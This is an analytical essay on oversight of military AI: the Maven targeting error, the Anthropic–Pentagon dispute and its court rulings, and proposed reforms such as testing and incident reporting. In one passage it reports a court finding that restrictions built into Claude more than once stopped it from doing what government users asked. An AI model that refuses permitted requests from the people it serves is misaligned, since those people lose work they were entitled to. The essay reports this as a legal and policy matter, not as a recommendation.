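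Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Both accounts could be true, because software that correctly processes an old record will still propose the wrong building. Whether the software should have warned someone about the record's age depends on what the Pentagon asked Palantir to build.

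If the leaks are accurate, different kinds of oversight could have caught different failures:

| Reported failure | Oversight most likely to catch it | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence and imagery | A purchase requirement that the software block old target files | A maximum age, and a named officer who answers for exceptions |
| Too much reliance on AI | Trials with operators at wartime speed | Errors planted in the test files, to see whether anyone notices |
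| Cuts to staff who protect civilians | Congress, through budgets or statute | Notice of the cuts before a war |
| A human check that missed the mistake | Reports of similar mistakes in exercises or earlier strikes | Staff who can report them without fear |

An occasional audit would have been much less useful than an automatic rule. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are dangerously out of date. An inspector who draws 50 files at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad file (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), which could expose a badly kept database. But the chance that the sample includes the file on one particular school is only 5%. A rule that checks the date on every file would catch it each time, provided the date is correct and commanders cannot click past the warning.

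Some of the best-known safeguards would probably have made no difference. A human reportedly approved the target, so neither bans on autonomous weapons nor the Pentagon's senior review of such weapons applied. A Tomahawk is a lawful weapon, so it would have passed a legal weapons review. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle was six years old, but there is no public evidence that anyone applied it to the target files. The French committee gave more relevant advice in 2022, when it recommended exercises with biased information and tests of whether people stay alert, but nobody in Washington was obliged to follow it.

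A general ethics board could not have spotted the school. Years earlier, it could have insisted on a limit for the age of target data, but the limit would have worked only if someone with authority over the software had adopted it.

### A supplier sets limits

Companies can refuse a ministry's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its usage policy for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

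Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. He also said the company had never objected to any particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

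The Pentagon's central argument was that a private company should not be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In court the government argued that Anthropic might withdraw its service at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon also feared the company could build in restrictions that officials could not monitor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This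 concern is serious because a commander in the middle of a battle cannot wait for a company to interpret its contract.

The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who decides. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But a promise to a supplier is harder to change than a department's own policy, and Hegseth may have wanted to remain free to change course.

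On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave those that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. The formal supply chain risk label followed in early March.

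The courts have since reached different results under different laws:

- **August 2026.** Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the procurement law that Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
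- **September 2026.** The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate label under a 2018 law, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The judges held that the department had acted over an essential contract term and not over the company's opinions about regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May.

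The September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In August Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

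Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it, while the appeals court pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds in beforehand, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a supplier can determine what a model will refuse to do before delivery and have no control over it afterwards. Testing before approval should reveal many of those refusals, but probably not the ones that appear only in unusual situations.

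Anthropic's limits were a weaker form of oversight than the argument about a veto suggests. They existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. In June Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Neither limit would clearly have covered that strike anyway, since a human reportedly approved the target.

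Still, Anthropic risked more than any ethics adviser has. It had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. An advisory body has nothing comparable to withhold. But a company's limits last only until the ministry finds another company willing to do the work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

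Anthropic is unelected, and its directors could change the policy at any time. The appeals court majority wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks. These are good reasons for a supplier not to make the final decision, but it does not follow that a secretary should decide alone and in private. Congress could pass legal limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons that would bind every supplier and secretary.

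### Reforms and their objections

The easiest reform is to require a ministry to answer each recommendation in public within, say, 90 days, either accepting it with a date and a responsible office or rejecting it with reasons. Secret details could go into a classified annex. Officials might write empty answers, and a minister who dislikes answering might ask for advice less often, but advisers who control their own agenda could raise issues without being asked. Even a bland reply would be useful if it contained a date, because parliament could ask a year later whether the work had been done. France's 25 recommendations on autonomy would be far easier to assess if the ministry had answered each one this way.

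Review at purchase milestones would bring advisers in while the design can still change. An ethics reviewer would examine the statement of need before a ministry invites bids, and the ministry could not proceed until it had the review or a deadline had passed. Before fielding, the reviewer would compare the test results with the original conditions.

The main objection is delay, which matters more in a war, when fielding a system late can also lead to deaths. A review limited to 20 working days could still take up nearly all of the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. Requiring the full review only for new kinds of use would help. A model already approved for logistics would need one before it was used to rank targets, but a routine update would only require repeating the model's tests.

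Giving the reviewer a veto would raise a harder objection about democratic accountability. If a veto left the army without a weapon it needed, voters could not remove the reviewer as they could a government. A minister should therefore probably be able to overrule a negative review, in writing and under his or her own name. A determined minister could still go ahead, but would find it more difficult to claim afterwards that nobody had seen the problem.

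Independent testing deals more directly with faults in the software. Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to make testing mandatory and to be more open about how it uses military AI. The testers should not report to the people who want the system, and they need enough staff to be able to reject it. The American testing office may no longer have enough staff for this. The usual objections are cost and secrecy. Automated tests are cheap to repeat for each new model, but trials with tired officers and realistic target files are slow, and few outsiders have the necessary clearance. Testing also does little to protect against a target database becoming less accurate after the trial, so the database would need some checking during use.

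Schwarz (2026) raises a deeper objection to relying on tests. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* argues that "responsible AI" is an elastic label, and that concentrating on legal compliance and technical requirements could weaken ethical thinking about war. A targeting program could pass every test and still help an army bomb more people than it otherwise would, and testers cannot settle whether that is acceptable. This is a reason to keep ethicists, or at least to keep asking their questions, but not a reason to test less.

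Incident reporting would collect evidence that tests miss. Suppose each of ten units finds two badly outdated target files a month. Any one unit would regard this as a nuisance, but a central office would receive 240 reports a year and could order a correction before one of the files led to a strike. Civil aviation has long learned from near misses this way. Armed forces have an extra reason to keep silent, because a list of weaknesses would help an enemy, and officers may fear for their careers. The central office could keep the reports secret, publish totals and protect people who report honestly. That protection should probably cover only near misses, because extending it to strikes that killed civilians could shield people who ought to be investigated.

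Parliamentarians with security clearance could have both access to secrets and an electoral mandate, which no ethics committee has. They could read the test results, question the officer who approved an exception and cut a programme's budget. They could also ask about staff cuts, which are outside the remit of most AI advisers. The American defence committees already receive annual reports on the approval of autonomous weapons, although these reports may not cover software like Maven.

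But cleared members cannot tell the public what they have read, so voters have to trust that they asked good questions. Party loyalty may also make members of the governing party reluctant to embarrass a minister, and most cleared members will need technical staff to understand a test report. A right to see secret files does little if the ministry can delay producing them, so the law would have to set a deadline for handing over the findings, even if incomplete, for instance 120 days after a strike that kills civilians. The Pentagon would have reached that deadline for Minab at the end of June.
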